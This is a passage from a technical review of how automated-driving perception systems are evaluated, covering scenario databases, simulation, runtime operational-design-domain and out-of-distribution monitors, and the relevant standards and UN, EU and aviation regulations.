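Japan's SAKURA project sorts scenarios by the part of the driving task they disturb. A cut-in disturbs the car's judgement of traffic, low sun disturbs its perception and a gust of wind disturbs its control. ISO 34502, the 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the same division. This division gives sensors more prominence than a list of traffic manoeuvres does, because engineers have to consider separately what could stop the car from detecting the other vehicle.

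The Japanese approach also includes a pass criterion, which is that an automated car should avoid every reasonably foreseeable accident that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. Speh and colleagues had similarly suggested a reference level for each scenario instead of one number for the whole car.

The cut-in example shows how this works. Suppose the careful driver takes one second to start braking, while the automated car takes half a second:

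| | Unavoidable collisions in 100 combinations of gap and speed difference |
|---|---|
| Automated car, 0.5 s delay | 9 |
| Careful driver, 1 s delay | 16 |

The car has to avoid a collision in the 84 combinations that the modelled driver can handle. It could also avoid one in seven more, but the criterion does not require it to. Engineers can apply this rule without knowing how often each cut-in occurs, so it avoids the problem that PEGASUS could not solve. But the result depends on the driver model. The modelled driver reacts only when the other car crosses the line, whereas a real careful driver might have anticipated the cut-in and already slowed down.

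Several national projects in Europe built separate scenario databases. *Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (2020) combines ideas from PEGASUS, the French MOOVE and the Dutch StreetWise, and treats a database of relevant scenarios as an "image of reality". The EU's SUNRISE project, which began in 2022, works on connecting such databases so that testers can search them through a common interface. Connecting them helps with situations that one country's recordings lack, such as trams or unfamiliar road signs, but the databases are still not independent, because the projects use much the same layers and look for much the same manoeuvres.

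### Generated scenarios

Engineers can also use generative models to create scenarios. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies. A large language model can turn a sentence or an accident report into a simulator script. Diffusion models and generative adversarial networks learn from recorded traffic and produce new movements that resemble it. In reinforcement learning, a program controls the other cars and earns a reward for making the automated car fail.

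Language models could be particularly useful for finding scenarios that a catalogue lacks. They are trained on descriptions of many more situations than any drone has recorded, so one might suggest a man kneeling beside a broken-down car even if the engineers listed only standing people. But its suggestions do not show how often each situation occurs, and it may repeat the same familiar accidents.

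Zhou and colleagues warn that a generated scenario can read well and still be physically impossible. Suppose that a model writes a cut-in that takes one second. To move 3.5 metres sideways in that time, the car has to accelerate sideways for half a second and then slow its sideways movement for another half, at

4 × 3.5 / 1² = 14 m/s²,

which is twice the acceleration assumed for hard braking. A program can easily reject this. It is harder to tell whether a possible scenario is realistic or worth testing. Zhou and colleagues found no standard measure of scenario quality, and all the earlier surveys they examined named validation as a major challenge.

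A more conventional method starts from what the car should be able to do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that an ODD specifies where a car may drive but not how it must behave there. They list 21 behaviours, including responding to a cut-in, and combine each with conditions from the six layers to produce families of scenarios. For example, "lane change" becomes a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a gap of two seconds. They call the list illustrative and leave measuring its coverage to future work.

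### Can a catalogue cover an open road?

A finite list can't contain everything that happens on a road, and traffic changes. A catalogue of city traffic made in 2010 would not have included e-scooters. Speh and colleagues call the context open and evolving, and say that someone has to keep observing traffic and adding to the database.

Statisticians can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a database is missing. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a database holds 20,000 recorded events and 40 types occur only once, about one further event in 500 will be of a new type. A team could use this to decide whether to continue recording.

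The road tests offer a second check, but they are also limited by distance. If the test cars drive 30,000 km without a surprise, the rule of three still allows one surprise every 10,000 km. At that rate, a customer who drives 10,000 km on motorways each year would meet about one a year. Most surprises are harmless, and this check requires much less driving than counting deaths, but a few months of road tests will reveal only the common omissions.

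Both checks require someone to notice that an event is new. For example, the man who kneels to change a tyre might now be on the hard shoulder of a motorway. If the ODD and the layers describe people only as "pedestrians", the program classifies the event as an existing scenario, "person beside a stationary vehicle". The engineers then vary his distance from the lane, the speed of the car and the rain. But the simulator's model of a person stands upright, so he is standing in all 100,000 runs.

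Scenarios derived from an ODD omit whatever the ODD omits, and adding more runs or parameter values doesn't fix this. PEGASUS partly remedies the problem because its recordings and accident reports do not come from the ODD. An engineer who watches the recording of a near miss may notice that the man involved was kneeling, but the database will keep this detail only if it has a field for it or stores the original video.

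### Simulated sensors and learned detectors

Cut-in tests were designed for the part of the system that decides when to brake. The result of a simulated test of the pedestrian detector depends on how the simulator represents the camera. Bosch built both phenomenological and physical models of cameras and radar for PEGASUS.

A phenomenological model imitates the effects of a sensor without reproducing how it works. The simplest kind takes the true list of objects from the simulator and removes or shifts some of them, such as those hidden behind a lorry. This is fast enough for 100,000 simulations, but the learned detector isn't used when the model supplies the list of objects directly. The engineers have to enter the detector's miss rate themselves, along with an assumption about how the misses cluster. That assumption can change the result by a factor of 10,000, as in the earlier example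 of five images, and the engineers can't use the simulation to check it.

A physical model calculates what reaches the sensor, and for a camera this can produce an image for the detector to process. As with synthetic training images, the detector may respond to differences from real images that people overlook. Bosch reports that its models reproduce many characteristics of the sensors, including their field of view and how one object hides another. Reproducing these characteristics matters for any system, but it does not show that a neural network makes the same mistakes in simulation as in reality.

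Comparing miss rates isn't enough to show this either. Suppose a team reconstructs 1,000 real encounters in the simulator, and the detector misses 50 people in the real images and 50 in the simulated ones. The rates are equal, but if the two sets of misses were unrelated, only two or three people would be in both. The team should therefore check whether the detector misses the same people in both sets of images. It can do so because PEGASUS transfers recordings from the road to the simulator.

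The developers' main reply is that they check the simulator against reality. According to elektroniknet's *Project Pegasus*, tests on the track validate the simulation results. This works well for braking distances and car movements. It works less well for the detector, because a track has few backgrounds and the pedestrians are usually dummies in the same few outfits. There are also few comparisons. If a team repeats 50 randomly chosen runs on the track and the outcome matches every time, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 6% of the other 99,950.

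## Detecting departure from the operating domain at run time

Simulations and track tests support claims only about conditions inside the ODD, so a car must stay within the ODD once it is on sale. If the ODD excludes heavy rain but the car can't detect when rain is heavy, it will keep driving in conditions the safety case does not cover. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* therefore holds that a safety case is incomplete without assurance that the system will not leave its ODD. A runtime monitor checks during the drive whether the car is still inside it.

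### Measuring the conditions

The monitor needs a value for every attribute. For the pedestrian detector's ODD, it could use these sources:

| Attribute | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | satellite position and a map | the map may be out of date |
| Road surface | wheel slip | available only when the car brakes or accelerates |
| Rainfall | rain sensor | detects water on the windscreen, not millimetres an hour |
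| Light at road level | light sensor on the roof | street lamps light the road unevenly |
| Road users | the perception system | misses whatever perception misses |
| Speed of the car | wheel sensors | small errors from tyre wear |

The entry for road users is circular. The ODD does not include horses, but the monitor can detect a horse on the street only if the perception system recognises one.

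An operator can check some conditions before a trip, for example by reading the weather forecast, but this doesn't help with sudden changes. In its list of events that can stop an automated vehicle, *Automated vehicles* (2026) counts local fog, flash ice and roadworks as failures inside the ODD. Another team might exclude fog from its ODD, but the car has to detect the fog either way.

### Deciding from an uncertain reading

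Suppose the car has a better rain sensor, which estimates rainfall with a standard error of 1 mm an hour. The ODD ends at 7.6 mm. If the alarm goes off at a reading of 7.6, it will miss almost half of the departures just beyond the limit. To catch 95% of them, engineers have to set the threshold at

7.6 − 1.645 × 1 ≈ 6.0 mm an hour.

When the true rainfall is 6.0 mm, which the ODD permits, half of the readings now cause an alarm. The car effectively loses the top fifth of its permitted rainfall range. Averaging four independent readings would halve the error and raise the threshold to 6.8 mm, but the car would take longer to react to a cloudburst.

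### Handing over or stopping

At Level 2, the system can warn the driver and switch off. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the usual rule for higher levels of automation is that, at the border of the ODD, the system either hands over to a user who is ready or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. This manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

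Both responses take time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h covers 139 metres before the driver is in control. If the monitor raises the alarm only at the border of the ODD, the car will therefore drive outside it, using a detector that nobody has tested there. Fog is particularly bad because it obscures the view of the camera, which the car needs to find a place to stop.

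Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, discuss stopping as a way to remain inside the ODD. This works if conditions worsen gradually and the car stops early enough. They also call for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different faults. For example, a car with a working camera might drive to the next parking space, while one whose camera has failed might have to stop in its lane.

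Another vehicle could hit a car that has stopped in its lane in fog, so "minimal risk" does not mean safe. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2024 that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault.

### Restricting the domain when a sensor degrades

Often the car doesn't have to stop. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes changing the car's ODD during operation. In Colwell's thesis on the same idea, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, the vehicle keeps a representation of its ODD in software and modifies it to match what the system can currently do. The response then depends on which functions still work.

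For example, suppose dirt on the camera cuts the pedestrian detector's range from 25 to 15 metres. With the same delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speed v on a dry road satisfies

0.5v + v²/14 = 15,

which gives 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², the result is 33 km/h. The software could therefore replace the original limits of 50 and 40 km/h with 40 and 30 km/h. If the car is going faster than the new limit, it slows down, and it needs to stop only if the restricted ODD excludes the road at any speed.

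Colwell's proof of concept, built at the University of Waterloo, shows that the design is feasible but not how much safer it makes a car. *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo's thesis at TU Delft, applies a similar idea to speed alone. A learned controller adjusts the speed continuously to keep the braking distance within the sensors' detection range, and Guo reports better safety margins in experiments.

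Some faults leave the ODD unchanged. Mut, of the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes the system's capability from its ODD. In one example, the system can handle braking forces of up to 3 kN, but the ODD extends only to 2 kN, so a fault that reduced the capability to 2.5 kN would not require restricting the ODD.

A fall in the detector's range is harder to notice than a broken camera, because a camera behind a misted windscreen still sends images. The car could record how far away each pedestrian is when the camera first detects them, and compare this with the distance at which the radar began tracking them. The car would need several encounters to detect a fall in range this way, and it may hit the first pedestrian before then.

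### Two kinds of runtime monitor

An ODD monitor checks named conditions, such as rain or road type. An out-of-distribution monitor measures how much an input differs from the training data. A common method describes each image by a list of feature values z, taken from inside a neural network, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average for the training images and Σ describes how the features vary, separately and together. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 160 has a distance of 3. Engineers might set the threshold so that 1% of held-out images exceed it. On the road the share will be higher if the street differs from the dataset.

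Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van onto a dry city street in daylight. Every ODD attribute is within its limits, so the ODD monitor raises no alarm. The out-of-distribution monitor may raise one if the training images contain nothing similar. Suppose instead that a diversion takes the car into a village, although its ODD permits only city streets. The ODD monitor can use the map to detect the departure. The out-of-distribution monitor is unlikely to react because the houses and parked cars look like those in the training images.

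Monitors that check for departure from the ODD and monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs can both miss a failure inside the ODD on a familiar kind of image. For example, a detector may overlook a person in dark clothing despite having trained on many similar images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a category, out-of-model-scope monitors, which look for signs that the model itself is wrong, such as a bounding box that suddenly disappears. The paper cites work by Guerin and colleagues showing that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones, so unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to errors.

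Hodge, Paterson and Habli make the same point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), using the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm even though its colour is irrelevant to the task. They criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe".

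Out-of-distribution monitors are attractive because they do not depend on a list of attributes. An ODD monitor does not check for conditions that the ODD omits, such as mist inside the windscreen, whereas an out-of-distribution monitor may react to the blurred image. The out-of-distribution monitor is less likely to react to a man kneeling to change a tyre, because he occupies a small part of an otherwise ordinary street scene.

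Safety also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. When SMIRK's safety cage rejected images of the road worker, those images could no longer trigger braking. Slowing down for unfamiliar images would have been safer.

A learned monitor also needs its own safety argument. Christensen and colleagues left neural out-of-distribution detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

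### Finding unfamiliar objects

A detector learns to treat unlabelled objects as background, so it may draw no box around the mattress, and a monitor that only scores existing boxes would then miss it. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) added a class for unknown objects and trained detectors to find them. For the training images, they used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street scenes and Grounding DINO to supply and check the boxes.

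The table compares one of their detectors with an ordinary detector, for which any box around an unusual object counted as a success:

| Test set | Found by ordinary detector | Found by new detector | False boxes per correct box, ordinary | False boxes per correct box, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 85.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 57.3% | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 64.6% | 7.1 | 2.1 |

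VOS, an earlier method that scores boxes the detector has already drawn, found only 3%, 40% and 17%. The new method slightly reduced average precision on ordinary objects, from 42.2 to 40.6.

This is a large improvement, but the new detector still missed 15% to 43% of the unusual objects, and at least half of its boxes were wrong. RoadAnomaly, where it missed the most, contains images from the web, including some of dense groups such as flocks of sheep. These test sets focus on unusual objects, so they do not show how many false boxes the detector would draw in an hour of normal driving.

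### Vision-language models as ODD monitors

Training a separate detector for every road marking and type of weather would take a lot of work. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can name many things without task-specific training (zero-shot use). Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether such models could recognise ODD conditions.

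Ünal and colleagues collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts, which they drew from ISO 34503 and work on automated driving. The concepts are 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 42 "trigger conditions" such as signs that are hard to read, 27 traffic signs and 12 kinds of weather. They left out moving objects. Each photograph is labelled with one concept and counts as a miss if the model does not name that concept.

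The miss rate varied widely with the wording of the instructions. Given a plain list of all the concepts, GPT-4o missed 60% of the labels. Dividing the task among five "experts", for instance on weather or signs, reduced this to 41%, and adding instructions to reason step by step reduced it to 27%. Asking the model to recheck its answers raised the miss rate to 64%, and asking it to identify the street type first raised it to 78%. Ünal and colleagues explain that early mistakes carried over into later steps.

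With the best instructions, the miss rates for four models were:

| Model | All | Markings | Scenery | Signs | Trigger conditions | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 28% | 25% | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 32% | 26% | 26% | 31% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 38% | 32% | 33% | 35% | 23% |
| Molmo-72B | 55% | 54% | 49% | 43% | 74% | 68% |

The weather category has only 120 photographs, so the differences among the first three models in that category could be due to chance. Most of the photographs show daytime scenes, and Ünal and colleagues chose them because the concept was clearly visible, so the models would probably do worse on images taken from a moving car at night. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

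The test has no false-alarm rate because each photograph has only one label, so the model's other answers cannot be checked. A second test, on a dataset of labelled street scenes called Mapillary Vistas, partly measures false alarms. GPT-4o missed 8% of the elements, and 18% of those it reported were wrong. Gemini missed only 2%, but 29% of those it reported were wrong. These scores are better than those in the first test largely because the dataset has fewer and more common types of element, such as roads and buildings.

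Ünal and colleagues conclude that a system that misses 27% of conditions is not good enough to be a car's only ODD sensor. The best instructions use more than 24,000 tokens (fragments of text) and submit each image five times, which is a lot of processing for continuous use. They consider the models more suitable for checking a route in advance, when a person can correct mistakes.

### Rare departures and frequent false alarms

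Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a driverless taxi leaves its ODD in one minute out of every 1,000. Its monitor detects 95% of these departures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, the results are:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the ODD | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Most are false because the taxi spends nearly all its time inside the ODD.

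In a fleet of 100 taxis, this means about 1.1 alarms a minute. If a taxi stops after each alarm and a remote employee needs three minutes to deal with it, an average of 3.3 employees are busy at any time, 3.0 of them with false alarms. The company needs more staff than that, because alarms arrive irregularly and a rainstorm can set off many at once. Each taxi spends about 3% of its time waiting. Some of those stops will be in traffic, where an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

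Staff who find nothing wrong after ten out of eleven alarms may also start to dismiss them too quickly. Hodge and colleagues warn that false alarms cause operators to distrust the monitor. A taxi somewhere in the fleet still leaves its ODD without an alarm about once every 200 minutes.

Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of minutes would make about half of the alarms real. The company could also require alarms in two consecutive minutes. If the errors were independent, this would detect 90% of the departures and make about 90% of the alarms real. But a dirty lens that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a minute later, and at 50 km/h the taxi travels another 833 metres in the extra minute. It would be better to restrict the domain at the first alarm, for example by reducing speed, and to stop only if the alarm continues. A false alarm would then delay the taxi by a few seconds instead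 of three minutes.

Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a monitor by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. The requirement should also state the unit of time. If a camera takes ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image means six false alarms a minute.

### Specifying data and monitors together

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in safety-critical systems, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. They identified 17 challenges, several of which affect both the training data and the runtime monitor. For example, interviewees had no good measure of variety in the data. They didn't know how much of it should show darkness, rain or snow, so they also had difficulty specifying which images a monitor should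 collect during operation to improve the dataset.

Interviewees found it equally hard to say what confidence score a monitor should require. One said that a supplier would not reveal how its model worked, so the team could see only the inputs and outputs. Heyn and colleagues recommend establishing how confidence scores relate to measured performance before using them in a monitor. If only 70% of bounding boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct, a threshold of 0.9 offers little protection.

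Monitors also need computing power, which is scarce in a car, and they can make the detector less useful. One interviewee said that a second check reduces the number of correct detections, as SMIRK's safety cage did. Another objected that companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when safety should depend on both.

The study can't show how common these problems are from ten interviews. But its recommendation to divide safety requirements between the model and the monitor is practical, and the rain sensor example shows why the two specifications depend on each other. With a threshold of 6.0 mm an hour, the monitor misses 5% of cases at 7.6 mm an hour and about 0.1% at 9 mm. The detector will sometimes operate in rain that its ODD excludes, so its training and test images should include rain above the ODD's limit, up to about 9 mm an hour.

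The safety argument should be developed together with the system, as Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) propose in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, using the response to leaving an ODD as their example. They warn that a team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around that evidence. For example, a team with a good rain sensor might argue at length that the car will detect heavy rain, but overlook that the car has no sensor for light at road level.

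## What standards and laws require

The rules a car has to meet determine whether anyone outside the company notices that it has no light sensor. Voluntary standards take effect mainly through contracts, such as when a carmaker requires its suppliers to follow one, while laws let an authority keep a vehicle off the market. Most of the newer rules require the developer to produce a safety argument with evidence but set no limit on misses. They differ in how closely they require the ODD, the dataset and the labels to be examined.

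### ISO 21448 and its four areas

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures that occur without a malfunction, which ISO 26262 does not cover. ISO 21448 pairs each functional insufficiency, in specification or performance, with a triggering condition, which is something in the scenario that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For example, a detector that ignores a kneeling man because nobody thought of kneeling people has arguably not malfunctioned. The insufficiency is that the specification omits posture, the triggering condition is a kneeling man in the lane, and the dangerous behaviour is that the car does not brake.

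The standard thus treats an insufficient specification as a cause of harm even if the code and training were faultless. Besides specification gaps, this category includes wrong rules, such as the supervisor's decision that labellers should not draw boxes around scooter riders.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses by day, and tests show that the car brakes | Area 2: tests show that the detector often misses a road worker |
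| Unknown | Area 4: someone crosses in a carnival costume, which nobody has tested, but the car would brake | Area 3: a man kneels to change a tyre, which nobody has considered, and the car would not brake |

Analysis and testing reveal scenarios in area 3, which moves them to area 2. The team can then improve the detector or restrict what the system does, for example by excluding unlit streets from the ODD.

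Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain in area 3, so the developer sets a limit on the remaining risk and calculates how much testing would support it. If the limit is one such scenario per 10,000 hours, the rule of three requires about 30,000 hours of driving without encountering one. The developer also justifies the limit, and a reviewer can reject a weak justification or a missing analysis.

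### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for the dataset, with requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance.

It also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset. For the pedestrian detector, the team would ask what could be wrong with the images or labels and what the car would then do. If the team had asked what happens when labellers omit a type of road user, they might have discovered the rule on scooters before training. The document does not specify how many images are enough or how many wrong labels are acceptable.

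UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a fully autonomous product. It lists many topics for the safety case to address, including how the vehicle detects that it has left its ODD and where its training data came from. Developers must cover some topics and can omit others if they explain why. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The lists bring in experience from outside the company, which helps developers find gaps in their specifications, but developers must define and defend an acceptable level of risk themselves.

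### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the texts fall under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes the US, Canada and China.

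Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, from Level 3 upwards. They therefore apply to the pedestrian detector if it is part of such a system, but not if it serves only emergency braking. Manufacturers have four main duties:

- **Safety management system:** an audited set of company processes that covers the product's whole life and the supply chain.
- **Safety case:** an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
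- **Tests:** evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
- **In-service reporting:** prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and safety data every year.

Driving outside the ODD is a reportable event, even without a crash. These reports could expose a weak ODD monitor after release, though a car that cannot detect that it has left the ODD may not record the event.

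A co-chair of the group responsible for the rules said they rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the drafting. An authority can still run its own confirmatory tests. A guidance proposal logged by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would allow these tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, so an authority could check, for example, what the car does when rain exceeds the ODD's limit.

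### What the UN texts say about the ODD and data

The definition of an ODD that accompanies GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* is almost the same as the one in SAE International's J3016.

The guidance document explains the regulations in more detail without adding duties. One proposal is for manufacturers to describe dependencies between ODD attributes and between their values. An example is the rule that the emergency braking car may drive at most 40 km/h on a wet road. Under another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer may not need to change the ODD to operate in a new city that lies within it. However, the safety case needs an amendment if the city's traffic laws or driving behaviour differ from those for which the manufacturer has shown compliance. This distinction is sensible because pedestrians can behave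 very differently on two streets with the same lanes, light and rain.

The guidance also suggests judging test coverage by the operating environment, the system's behaviour, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, and warns that none of these is enough on its own. But the regulations do not yet have a common taxonomy for describing an ODD. The drafting group listed such a taxonomy among the topics missing from the original versions. Two manufacturers can describe the same street with different attributes, so an assessor has to work out whether they mean the same thing.

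None of the duties that Sandhu and colleagues list mentions training datasets or labels. The regulations assume that the software will not keep learning and changing its behaviour in the car, but they cover the images used to train it beforehand only as far as the safety case relies on them. An assessor can ask why a manufacturer believes that its detector finds children at night, and the answer should refer to the training data. But the manufacturer could answer with test results alone, and they might never discuss the annotation guideline.

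The Netherlands has proposed a separate management system for AI that would cover the data life cycle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' document log (2026). The system would regulate the company's processes without specific tests for AI. According to a British paper in the same log, some assessment provisions in UN Regulation No. 185 have no matching requirement, and some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. An assessor who wants to reject a system under one of these requirements may find it hard to show how the system failed.

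### When the UN rules take effect

A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object to UN Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at about the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier date, roughly one month after adoption.

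The global regulation has no comparable date for manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, countries are expected to begin putting all or part of such a text into their own law, and a country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The updated guidance may include a chapter on the safety case.

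China has moved faster, with its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rules would build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities have specified in more detail what they want to know about data. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal turns the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications for aviation. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is not law, and EASA planned a second one to apply the specifications in particular fields of aviation.

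The proposal builds on a concept paper from 2024, in which EASA asks applicants to do the following:

1. List the parameters of the learned component's ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system.
2. Write data quality requirements and collect data for that ODD.
3. Check the labels.
4. Verify that the datasets are complete and representative.

If a pedestrian detector had to meet these objectives, an assessor could choose one parameter, such as light, and ask to see the images for each part of that parameter's range. The result would still depend on what counts as complete, and MLEAP found that no tool could determine this on its own.

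A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been working on an industry standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Kaakai and colleagues' separate ODDs for the aircraft, its systems and the learned model come from this work. The standard focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service. Its development process includes data requirements alongside requirements on the model, so a reviewer can trace them. The aviation authority would still have to accept the standard as a way for applicants to show compliance.

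### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act makes dataset quality a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also have suitable practices for collecting and labelling data, stating what the data are supposed to represent, examining them for bias and identifying gaps.

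The Act does not use the term ODD. Its nearest equivalent is a rule that the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. An assessor could object to a dataset of streets in summer for a system intended for Finland, but would find it harder to object to a particular rate of missing boxes, because the Act sets no numerical limit.

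Article 10 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Vehicle law largely governs them, but the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Aviation has a similar arrangement, which is part of the reason for EASA's proposal.

The same detector can fall under different rules depending on its use. A camera that finds pedestrians to control traffic lights would probably count as a safety component in managing road traffic, so Article 10 would apply to its training images. If a carmaker installed the same model in a car, Article 10 would not apply directly.

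*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as managing road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay matters for the traffic lights but changes little for the car, whose manufacturer must follow vehicle law anyway.

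### Fixed tests or a safety case

Older vehicle regulations rely much more on fixed tests. UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars, including the running example. In its pedestrian test, a dummy moves straight across the car's path at 5 km/h in daylight, and the regulation sets the highest permitted impact speed for each approach speed. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has a formula for cut-ins. If v is the difference in speed in metres per second and the other car keeps a constant speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the gap in metres is more than

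v²/12 + 0.35v,

provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 8.7 metres. The car in the earlier cut-in example needed 9.1 metres, so it would fail unless it began to react before the other car crossed the line.

Two laboratories should get nearly the same result from this test, and a buyer can compare any two cars tested this way. But a car that brakes for the dummy can still fail to detect kneeling people, scooter riders and anyone in the dark. A manufacturer that knows the test can also collect many training images that resemble it.

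The rules give assessors quite different grounds for rejection:

| Rule | Who judges | Main grounds for rejection | Largely left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | a customer or reviewer | missing or poorly justified analysis | limits on the remaining risk |
| UL 4600 | an independent assessor | a required topic missing, or a claim without evidence | what risk is acceptable |
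| UN Regulation No. 185 | the approval authority | a failed audit, doubtful simulations or an unconvincing safety case | the extent of the ODD |
| AI Act, Article 10 | the developer or an outside body, depending on the product | unsuitable data or poor data management | numerical limits |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | the approval authority | too high an impact speed in the test | most situations outside the test |

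Supporters of safety cases rightly argue that a regulator can't write a fixed test for every street and technology in advance. A safety case can cover an end-to-end driving model that produces no list of pedestrians. But Japan has asked the UN group to examine such models separately, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to find the cause of an accident.

The US industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported the global regulation but, in comments on the draft, objected that it was vague. Manufacturers would have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough, and the draft did not say how to measure a competent and careful driver. The group wanted objective measures based on scenarios, and doubted that any country's authorities have the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the required depth. US law adds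 a practical difficulty, because it requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and has manufacturers certify their own cars.

The Alliance also sees little benefit in requirements on the ODD beyond those of ISO 34503. It argues that manufacturers already have a reason to define the ODD precisely, since a loose definition means more testing. This is true if the authority demands evidence for the whole ODD, but manufacturers can also reduce testing by narrowing the ODD. Two manufacturers might both report one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, even though one detector has a harder job because its ODD includes rainy nights and the other's permits only dry days.

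The recitals of the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving call for both a safety management system and parameters that define the relevant traffic scenarios. The parameters set a common minimum for manufacturers, and the safety case can cover what the parameters leave out.

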